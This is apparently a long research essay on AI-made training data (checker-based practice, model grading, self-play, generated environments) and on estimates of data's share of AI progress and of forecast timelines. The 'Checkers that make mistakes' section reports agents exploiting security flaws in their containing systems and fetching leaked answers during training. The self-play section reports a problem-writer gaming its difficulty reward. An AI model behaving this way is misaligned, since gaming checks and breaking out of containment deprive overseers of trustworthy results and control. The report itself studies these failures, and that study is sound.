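A milder loss of variety already appears within one generation. Niklaus and colleagues found that 7,619 of 10,000 mathematics problems written by Qwen 3 opened with the same word, while problems written by SmolLM2 had 1,897 different openings. SmolLM2 followed instructions less reliably, and only 68% of its outputs in a smaller sample had complete solutions, yet models trained on its text performed better than models trained on Qwen 3's.

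### Practising on problems with a checker

In the third method, a developer starts with problems and a checker, a program that compares answers with a key or runs tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the checker scores them, and the developer trains on the results. This can produce solutions that no person wrote and that the model would usually fail to find.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems and makes 16 attempts at each. About 3,200 of the 16,000 attempts are correct. The chance that all 16 attempts at a problem fail is 0.8^16, or 2.8%, so the checker should find at least one correct solution for about 972 of the problems. With one attempt at each, the model would have solved about 200. The developer discards the roughly 12,800 failures and trains the successor on the correct solutions.

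The general formula, for a model with solve rate p that makes n attempts, is:

*chance of at least one correct solution = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

With 16 attempts, it gives:

| Solve rate | Correct attempts per problem | Problems with at least one correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.16 | 15% |
| 5% | 0.8 | 56% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 97% |
| 50% | 8 | Over 99.9% |

On 1,000 harder problems that the original model solves only 1% of the time, 16,000 attempts would produce usable data on about 149 problems. A successor that solves them 5% of the time would produce usable data on about 560 with the same number of attempts. To match that, the original model would need about 82 attempts per problem instead of 16, or about five times the compute. A stronger model can therefore produce training data on problems that would have required much more compute from its predecessor, and training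 on that data can make the next model stronger again.

The figure of 972 is close to the best case, because the example assumes that attempts are independent and that every problem has the same solve rate. In practice, a model that misreads a problem once will often misread it again. At the other extreme, a model with an average solve rate of 20% might solve 200 problems every time and the other 800 never. The checker would still keep 3,200 correct solutions, but they would cover only 200 problems, all of which the model already solves reliably. Real problem sets fall in between. In *Agent-World* (2026), which generated tasks for AI agents, a model solved most tasks only once in ten attempts, a few every time and some never.

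Developers often use the failures too. In a common form of reinforcement learning, they score each attempt relative to the others at the same problem and make the better ones more likely. A group in which every attempt gets the same score teaches the model nothing. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, give the chance of this for G attempts with solve rate p:

*chance of no signal = p^G + (1 − p)^G*

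When a model's attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, there is no difference between them to learn from. With 16 attempts, the chance of this is about 3% at a solve rate of 20%, but 85% at 1% or 99%. A problem set therefore becomes less useful for training as the model improves, and the developer has to find harder problems.

Most of the work goes into generating attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes running a strong model on 5,000 generated cases and keeping only the 1,198 results that passed checks for both success and format. Training on one kind of problem can also improve performance on others. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that practice on coding tasks improved mathematics, general reasoning and other kinds of agent work.

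It is uncertain whether this kind of practice creates new abilities or mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reviews research in which models that train on their own output get more first attempts right, while their answers become less varied and generalise less well. In the worked example, a model that became reliable on the first 1,000 problems without improving on the harder set would be more useful, but its successor would do no better on the harder problems.

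### Checkers that make mistakes

A weak checker does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose the checker in the worked example also accepts 2% of wrong solutions. On the original problems, it would accept 256 wrong solutions and 3,200 correct ones, so about 7% of the training data would be wrong. On the harder problems, which the original model solves 1% of the time, it would accept about 317 wrong solutions and only 160 correct ones, so about two thirds of the data would be wrong.

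Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because it rewards whatever passes the check and so trains the model to find the checker's weaknesses. DeepSeek frequently saw this while training V4.1-Flash. Its agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the systems that contained them, and obtained leaked answers from services that distribute software packages. DeepSeek responded with tighter access controls and network rules. Formal proof is much harder to cheat, but few tasks come with a formal definition of success. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) used formal proof to check programs written in Rust, and the model kept improving as the number of generated questions grew.

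### Grading without a checker

Developers can use a model to grade answers to tasks that a program can't check, such as writing a persuasive essay or a sensible research plan. The model often grades against a list of criteria, and the developer trains the successor towards the answers that score well. Running the grader on every answer takes far more compute than comparing two numbers.

*QUEST* (2026) applied the idea to research agents that search for facts and write reports with citations. It organised the criteria for each generated task into a tree. Its largest model did best overall across eight benchmarks among recent agents with downloadable weights. The training also included other stages, so the result does not show how much the grading contributed.

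Agreement among a model's own answers can also take the place of an answer key. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a model wrote its own problems, answered each several times and treated the most common answer as correct. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 94.8% and 60.0% on two tests, against 82.6% and 55.3% for a version rewarded only for the format of its answers. Relying on agreement is risky on hard problems. If a model gets the right answer 20% of the time but makes one particular mistake 30% of the time, training will usually reward the mistake.

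The grader's judgement limits what the successor can learn. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) makes this point about its own method, which improved models on conversational tasks without any outside training data. A successor gets no reward for writing improvements that its grader can't recognise, and it may learn to write whatever the grader overrates.

Progress through AI-made data could be uneven across fields. Chan and colleagues note that mathematics and coding have fast, reliable feedback, while advances in fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. They place AI research closer to mathematics and coding, because an agent can change a training method and quickly see whether it helped.

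### Generating tasks and environments

Models use up problems as they practice, and people write new ones slowly. Liu and colleagues note that the data for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated phone apps, took five months of human effort. A model can do similar work cheaply. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) reports generating 1,040 environments for $80, about 8 cents each, while a person would need hours per task.

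The model uses a short description, existing software or a record of real work to produce a task, a simulated setting and a checker. In DeepSeek's pipeline for coding tasks, one agent chooses a starting point in a real project and decides what a solution must achieve. A second agent sets up the software and tests, several others attempt the task, and another inspects the results for errors and ways to cheat. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes through the process again.

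AI-made training environments need to be inspected before use. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, AI-made web environments could be completed. Training on these tasks gave weak results because agents often failed due to broken environments rather than their own actions.

Apple's *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on generated environments. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 simulated apps and 458,752 tasks, each with a checker. GLM-5.2 attempted each task up to four times, and the researchers kept its first success. They trained 849 smaller models on different selections of these successes. Training on the full collection raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on AppWorld's harder test set from 26.4% to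 77.0%.

Part of this gain came from distillation, because the small models were copying GLM-5.2, but the choice of tasks also mattered. With a few hundred tasks, drawing them all from eight apps worked best. From about 4,000 tasks upwards, using all 64 apps was clearly better, and models trained on only eight levelled off much lower. *ReSyn* (2026) likewise found that more environments helped even when the total number of problems stayed the same. A developer therefore can't get the same benefit by producing more variations on a few environments.

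### Self-play

Models can also write their own training problems as they learn, a method researchers call self-play. The problem-writer earns a reward for problems that are difficult but possible for the solver, so in principle the problems get harder as the solver improves. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), an early version for language models, one model played both roles and used no outside data.

Liu and colleagues adapted self-play to longer tasks. Their problem-writer explores an environment, completes a task there and saves the final state as the check for other attempts. Completing the task first guarantees that it is possible. On AppWorld, a 30-billion-parameter agent that practised on these tasks succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 62.7% for one that practised on tasks written by people. People had still built the environment, so the experiment replaced only part of their work.

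Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tested how long self-play can continue. They took 3,323 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and had a 7-billion-parameter model write easier versions of the ones it had not yet solved. After about 200 rounds, the model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The small model had the advantage of making 6.3 million attempts and training on the same problems. Still, it solved almost 10% of the problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved.

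They also showed one way self-play can fail. When they rewarded the problem-writer only for difficulty, it learned to string many statements together with "or", and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver got more problems to practise on but learned less from them. Adding a third model to score each problem for relevance and clarity prevented this but raised the estimated long-run solve rate only from 65.5% to 67.1%.

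Such failures are common. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a study which found that self-play collapses by default unless developers control what enters the training data and tie the rewards to reality. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which new questions look different but exercise the same skills.

### Which gains grow as models improve

Rewriting pretraining text seems to provide mostly a one-time gain. Switching from raw web text to a good mixture that includes rewritten text helps a lot, but replacing a competent rewriting model with a much stronger one adds little. Harder kinds of rewriting may be an exception, since one rewriting instruction needed a 4-billion-parameter model.

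Distillation improves the student model each time a better teacher model appears, but the gains shrink to nothing as the student catches up. It helps smaller models and companies that are behind much more than it helps the strongest model, which has no better model to copy.

The gain from practice with a checker grows as models improve, because a stronger model can solve harder problems in the same number of attempts. The gain lasts only as long as the supply of suitable problems. If models become better judges, AI grading could make problems in more subjects usable, and generated tasks could add to the supply in subjects that already have checkers.

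Task generation probably has the most room to grow. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training the model that wrote problems, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the writer could produce, and progress slowed. DeepSeek now trains its models to build better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness. But it is hard to estimate how much more a successor would learn from tasks written by a stronger model. Szot and colleagues used a single model to build all their environments, and Bailey and colleagues kept the size of their model fixed, so neither experiment measured this.

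## How much of past progress came from better data

Developers have been improving their training data for years, but researchers usually count data and algorithms together, which makes it hard to estimate the value of better data from past progress. For example, *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025) lists synthetic data and the pruning of existing data under algorithmic improvement.

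### Estimates of the yearly gain

The simplest way to measure software progress is to track how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. If one model reached a score with 10^24 FLOP and another matched it two years later with 10^23, software improved tenfold in two years, or about 3.2x a year. But few models have both a known compute figure and comparable test scores, so a single pair can distort the result. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's newsletter on software progress, gives an extreme example. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year.

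Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The data covered each model's size, the amount of text it trained on, and its loss on standard collections of text. They assumed that better software has the same effect as making models and datasets larger by a constant percentage every year, and looked for the percentages that fitted best. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a 2.8x reduction each year (2^(12/8)).

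Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. They combined 38 benchmarks into one score and assumed this relationship:

*capability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives about 6x a year. The result depends heavily on k, which they estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives 4x a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20x.

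Anson Ho's collection also includes an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and one by Scher.

| Estimate | Method | Central figure per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Statistical model, using loss | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Statistical model, using benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x |
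| Scher | Compute needed for a fixed score | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Anson Ho's best guess | Judgement, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

Anson Ho is the first author of two of these studies, so the estimates are less independent than they look. Parker Whitfill has argued that the loss-based estimate could be badly biased, because it assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. None of the studies fully captures post-training, since companies publish little about how much compute they use for it. Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, start from these same rates, so they are uncertain for the same reasons.

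### Millidge's case for data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart. If software progress were 10x a year, it would have totaled about a millionfold over that time, yet the two models' algorithms do not look very different. Anson Ho thinks better data explains most of such gains, and considers Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) the best argument for this.

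Millidge argues that forecasters should model compute, algorithms and data separately, because a large fraction of what they call algorithmic progress is really data progress. In his experience, few recent algorithmic changes had a massive effect. The main exceptions are reinforcement learning on checkable problems and a stage of training between pretraining and post-training, and both depend on good data. He admits his evidence is "theoretically just vibes".

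His best example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He says their architectures and training setups are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. This is good evidence that the improvement didn't come from a new architecture, but weaker evidence of how much came from better data, because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model of the same size on more text uses more compute. Some of Qwen3's advantage therefore comes from ordinary scaling.

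Millidge also points to Microsoft's Phi models as an example of large gains at a fixed size and compute budget. But other models generated much of Phi's textbook-style training text, and that budget excludes the compute used for those models. Kang and colleagues also found that models trained on textbook-style text predicted ordinary writing badly, so Phi's advantage may be largest on benchmark-style questions.

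The other main evidence is how much AI laboratories spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, which Millidge believes came mostly from the big laboratories. Laboratories also buy RL environments, including near-perfect copies of popular websites. This spending shows that they expect data to help, but it doesn't measure how much capability they gained from it. Millidge says they still spend far more on compute.

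Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. Developers now train on material that closely resembles the tests, and scores go up. If he is right, data probably accounts for a larger share of progress on benchmarks than of progress in general ability. Anson Ho adjusts only slightly for this, because models generalise to some extent beyond what they were trained on.

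### Old and new data at the same compute

Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) did something close to this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset gave a 12x efficiency gain over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave 3.7x.

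These two gains overlap. Multiplied together, they come to about 44x, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. If both separate figures start from the 2019 recipe and dataset, data's share of the joint gain depends on which improvement is counted first.

| Improvement counted first | Gain credited to data | Gain credited to the recipe | Data's share of the total |
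|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12x | 1.25x | 92% |
| Recipe | 4x | 3.7x | 52% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling of efficiency counts equally. Data has the larger share in either order, but only slightly larger when the recipe comes first.

The result may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han used less than a millionth of a frontier model's compute in their biggest runs, and they argue that much of the value of newer recipes comes from keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment can't measure. The result also depends on their choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a dataset that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the web pages it replaced, probably because the benchmarks test little of what it adds.

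There is also direct evidence that data filtering helps less at larger scales. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the text as often as was useful. Most of the filters improved the smallest models. Models with about 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text if they trained for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. They project that filtering the full web crawl could stop helping at around 10^30 FLOP. That is thousands of times more compute than today's largest runs use, so filters probably still help frontier models, but less than they help small ones.

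Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later a small public project called nanochat matched the model for $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests, as a rough breakdown, that this 600-fold fall could consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from running the hardware more efficiently and 8x from better data. Data would then account for a little under half of the gain that didn't come from cheaper hardware. This is similar to the lower of the two shares above, but the 8x is a guess, and Byrnes has no experience training language models.

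### The case for a few big algorithms

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute most of the measured gain to two changes in algorithms. They trained small LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text and removed improvements to see how much each contributed. Most contributed less than 2x, and together they contributed less than 10x. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 6.3x to 26x in the paper's original version.

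The growth follows from the slopes of the two loss curves. In the revised paper, the reducible part of the loss falls as compute^−0.067 for the LSTM and as compute^−0.093 for the Transformer. Setting the losses equal gives:

*Transformer's efficiency gain ∝ (LSTM's compute)^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = (LSTM's compute)^0.28*

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 1.9. Extending the original curves to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000x, close to the 22,000x that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. The revised paper has a lower total of 3,360x at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for 2023. This total is the product of 352x from the move to Transformers, 3.7x from a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more text, and 2.6x from everything else.

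The obvious weakness is the extrapolation. As Epoch AI points out, the original LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so estimating a figure for 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating at least a millionfold beyond the data. The revised figure requires extrapolating almost as far. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the gap between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller. If the curve still has to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. Without that constraint, it ranges from 17x to 2,160,000x. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is much more secure than any total, and the close match with the earlier 22,000x should be given little weight.

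The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and Gundlach and colleagues name data selection as one of several things that could explain the difference. Based on other research, they judge that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though a tenfold gain has been claimed for one newer dataset.

However, they did no experiments on datasets, and their measure would miss much of what better data does. In *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter observed that the 22,000x figure and the attempt to explain it are both based on loss. A thousand worked algebra problems might make a model much better at algebra without helping it predict ordinary web pages. A coauthor of the paper replied that they do not claim that data fills the gap or that their results explain improvements in capability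 more broadly.

So Gundlach and colleagues mostly explain why predicting text takes less compute than it did in the days of the LSTM, while Millidge mostly explains why recent models do better on tasks. The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM can't account for Qwen3's lead over Llama 2, because Qwen3 and Llama 2 are both Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that the efficiency of a series of modern models appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2x when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

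That 2x comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, and it may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20, and the advantage again grows with compute. Algorithms may therefore explain more of the recent progress than Millidge thinks. But Anson Ho notes that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, and better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need more compute to help.

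### Counting the teacher's compute

When a small model learns from a large one, researchers usually count only the small model's training compute. Leaving out the compute that went into the large model makes the small one look like a breakthrough in efficiency.

Suppose last year's methods needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score. This year a company reaches the same score with a student model that takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, an apparent gain of 50x. The student learned from the answers of a teacher model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and producing those answers took another 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

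| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2 × 10^23 | 50x |
| Training the student and producing the answers | 5 × 10^23 | 20x |
| The same, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 9 × 10^23 | 11x |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 4.5 × 10^24 | 2.2x |

Counting all of the teacher's training compute removes most of the gain. The remaining gain comes from the better methods that let the company train a teacher of this quality with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher were used equally for ten students, it would be reasonable to count a tenth of its compute toward each.

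Which row is right depends on the question. A forecast of how soon a capability could first appear should include all the compute used to train the teacher, because the student can't exist without it. That compute should be left out when estimating how much a rival with access to the teacher's answers would need to catch up. Estimates of software progress that mix students with models trained from scratch don't suit either purpose well.

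Distillation does not explain all the measured progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data to avoid this problem and still found progress of about 6x a year. But they could exclude only the models they knew were distilled, and developers don't always disclose what they trained on. Synthetic text in a pretraining dataset causes a milder version of the same problem.

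### How much of the data AI made

Even an exact figure for data's share of past progress would not show how much AI-made data contributed. Developers also pay doctors, programmers and other experts to write questions and answers, buy environments that people built, and collect and filter web pages more carefully. Patel and Han's 12x comes almost entirely from collecting and filtering. They tested no new methods of generating synthetic data and no expert-written data, so the best available experiment in favour of data provides almost no evidence about the static role that forecasts put in the baseline.

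Much of the progress attributed to better data may have come from research work. Designing a data filter improves the training process, so under Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule it would count towards the speed-up if an AI did it. Patel and Han report a remark by Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements to datasets look like things automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results. A forecaster could therefore accept that data drove most past progress and still expect an R&D-only multiplier to capture much of the future acceleration.

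For small models on general-knowledge tests, better data probably produced at least half of the gain in pretraining efficiency between 2019 and 2025. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for frontier models or for post-training, where developers use AI-made data most heavily, so the share of overall progress that came from better data could plausibly be small or very large.

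## How a speed-up figure becomes a date

To turn a speed-up into a date, a forecaster also needs a starting date and an estimate of how long the remaining work would take without the speed-up. In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027. They estimated how many years people would need to go from each milestone to the next by themselves, then shortened those years using the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software progress goes when AI does research work. Their baseline includes AI-made training data, so that data can affect the forecast date only through the estimates of how long people would take.

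| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years people would need to reach the next milestone | Simulated median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than any human one | 250 | 95 | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence, vastly better than people at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | – |

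At the medians, the three steps would take people 118 years, but in the forecast they take about one year. The ranges are very wide, with the 80% interval for artificial superintelligence running from June 2027 to after 2100.

### From faster researchers to faster software

To estimate the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a simpler case, in which digital copies that work 30 times as fast replace all of a company's researchers. The company has no more compute than before, so each researcher has 1/30 as much per hour of working time. In a small poll of AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that they would progress at 60% of their current rate with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40%, because work at the leading companies probably depends more on compute, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth. Researchers who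 work 30 times as fast but get 22% as much done per hour of working time make 30 × 0.22 = 6.6 times the progress, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round to 7.

Redwood Research's rule raises the labour speed-up to the power 0.55, so a 30-fold labour speed-up gives about 6.5. The two calculations therefore assume nearly the same compute bottleneck, though both rely on guesswork.

Getting from the simple case to the real milestone takes three adjustments. The company would have 30 times as many AI researchers as it had people, which Kokotajlo and Lifland guess multiplies the speed-up by another 3. All of them would be as good as the best human researcher, which multiplies it by 2.5. But copies of one system share its blind spots, which roughly halves the total. The resulting speed-up is 26x, with a 90% interval of 8x to 139x.

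Kokotajlo and Lifland also used a survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. On average, the employees estimated that overall progress would be about 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get a figure for software alone, multiplied by 2.5 for the better researchers, and got 24, which they rounded to 25.

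The multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder has weaker support. They assume that coding itself goes about 100 times as fast, and estimate how much the abundance of code would help with everything else:

| Effect | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Moving compute quickly to the most urgent project | 1.5x to 3x |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2x to 2x |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2x to 2x |
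| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8x to 1x |

The biggest effect depends on how companies divide compute among teams. Suppose a team normally gets 20% of its company's compute. Giving the team all of the compute today might make its project go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With superhuman coders, the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one finished, so the project could go nearly 5 times as fast.

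Multiplying the factors gives 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce to 5. But when they extended this method to the superhuman AI researcher, they got 417 and rejected it as too high. The five employees also estimated individual effects like these, and the product of their estimates was about 14, almost three times their direct answer. People seem to overestimate a speed-up when they break it into parts. The true value for the superhuman coder could therefore be well below 5, although the error compounds less when there are fewer factors.

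The last two multipliers extrapolate beyond the ability of any human researcher. Eight people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25x, and Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute 3.25x of this to better choice of experiments. They define the superintelligent researcher as twice as far above the best human, on a logarithmic scale, as the best human is above the median. Squaring 3.25 and multiplying by 25 gives 264, close to the 250 they use.

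### From software to overall progress

Overall progress also depends on how fast training compute grows, and faster research does little for that in the short run. If compute and software each supply half of normal progress, and AI multiplies software progress by m, then:

*overall speed-up = (1 + m) / 2*

If software supplies half of normal progress, a multiplier of 5 makes overall progress 3 times as fast, and a multiplier of 25 makes it 13 times as fast. For example, suppose training compute and software efficiency each double twice a year, so effective compute doubles four times. With a multiplier of 5, software efficiency doubles ten times a year, and effective compute doubles twelve times. If software supplies two thirds of normal progress, as Redwood Research assumes, the same multipliers make overall progress 3.7 and 17 times as fast.

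Whether to use this formula depends on what the human-only years include. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 4 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher assumes fixed hardware and no larger training runs. All the progress comes from software, so they can use the full multiplier. The estimates for the earlier stage, up to the superhuman coder, include recent growth in compute, as Lifland explained in a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast. Dividing them by the software multiplier would wrongly apply the speed-up to the progress that comes from bigger training runs. With a multiplier of 5, 4 years of ordinary progress would shrink to 0.8 years instead of the correct 1.3.

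### From a multiplier to a wait

The multiplier rises while the work is going on, because each improvement produces somewhat better AI researchers. Let x be the fraction of the step that the company has completed, measured in human-only time, and suppose the multiplier rises exponentially from 5 at the start to 25 at the end. At any point it is 5 × 5^x, so the wait is:

*wait = 4 × ∫ dx / (5 × 5^x), from x = 0 to 1*

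*= (4/5) × (1 − 1/5) / ln 5 ≈ 0.40 years*

That is a little under five months. The wait would be 0.8 years at a constant multiplier of 5 and 0.16 years at a constant multiplier of 25.

The first two human-only years take about 3.3 months and the last two take about 1.5, so the starting multiplier matters more than the final one. Halving the starting multiplier from 5 to 2.5 lengthens the wait to 0.63 years, while halving the final one from 25 to 12.5 lengthens it only to 0.52.

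Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave a median of 0.3 years, lower than the calculation above because it includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Adding this chance and their 80% range of 1.5 to 10 human-only years to the calculation lowers its median to about 0.34 years and gives a 90th percentile of 0.96 years, close to their published 0.95. The simulation adds very little to the hand calculation besides uncertainty, so anyone who doubts the result would do best to examine the inputs.

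The human-only time is probably the least reliable of these. The 4-year figure combines guesses about what the coder might still lack, from suitable training environments to a new scientific idea. The 19 years for the next step come from a simple model of diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it took 10 years of research to produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that people would need another 5 to produce one as good as the best. Total effort therefore grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so effort must grow by that factor twice, and 15 × 1.5² is about 34, or 19 more years. If the earlier step had taken people 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years.

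Other forecasters expected a slightly longer wait between the coder and the researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland report four forecasts from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, with a combined median of 0.55 years. The extra three months makes little difference to when the superhuman researcher arrives, but a five-year delay in the coder would delay everything after it.

### The December 2025 revision

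When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model, its forecast date for the superhuman coder moved later by nearly five years. Both versions extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. They allow for AI speeding up research along the way, and estimate when the horizon will be long enough for AI to do all of a company's coding. With Lifland's median inputs, the date moved from January 2027 in the old version to December 2031 in the new one.

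| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI research work before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Updated estimates, mostly about the time horizon trend | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years came from METR's measurements being lower than expected. The delay also depends on which version of the old model is used for comparison. The version that assumed steady exponential growth in the time horizon gave a date of September 2028, which makes the delay 3.25 years.

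The two years in the top row have two causes. One is that the old timelines model ignored diminishing returns. In that model, if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software would improve twice as fast forever. The forecasters had not realised they were assuming this.

As a simplified example, suppose the total research effort ever spent on AI software doubles every year, and each doubling improves the software by the same factor. AI then makes researchers permanently twice as productive. At first, software improves twice as fast as it would have without AI's help. After a year it improves only 1.33 times as fast, and after two years 1.14 times, because the company has already used up the easier ideas. The company ends up about one year ahead of where it would have been, whereas under the old assumption it would be five years ahead after five years. In the new model, AI can still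 keep software progress accelerating, but only if the uplift keeps rising.

The other cause is that the new model has smaller speed-ups from AIs that fall short of the superhuman coder. The old model assumed that AI halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in log effective compute, would provide half of the eventual speed-up, also measured on a log scale. If the speed-up rises from 1x to 5x, the halfway value is the square root of 5, or about 2.2x. The AI Futures Project now thinks these intermediate speed-ups were too high. About half of the overestimate came from a bug in how the old model filled in these values, and the other half from an optimistic choice of method.

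Adding experiment compute to the model also limits how much AI can contribute. The old model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so a shortage of chips could not hold back a huge number of AI coders.

In the rebuilt model, the research speed-up also rises more slowly after the coder arrives. In the *AI 2027* version, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took 6 months, five doublings would take about 17 months. In the new model's median case, with only research taste improving, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, and five would take about 45 months. But the new model also includes growing compute, which the old one left out, so the real difference is smaller. Successive doublings still get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations.

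### Extrapolating coding uplift

Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The future trend in time horizons is also uncertain. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that assuming a steady exponential growth rate instead of a rising one delayed his date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster trend of recent models changed the date to 2030.

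In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues therefore introduced a method based on coding uplift, the labour speed-up for software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the extra productivity, so an AI that doesn't help at all scores zero. The wait is then:

*wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]*

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2x today and 20x for the Automated Coder, with the extra productivity (the uplift minus 1) doubling every 5 months. The extra productivity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

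Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input changed | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
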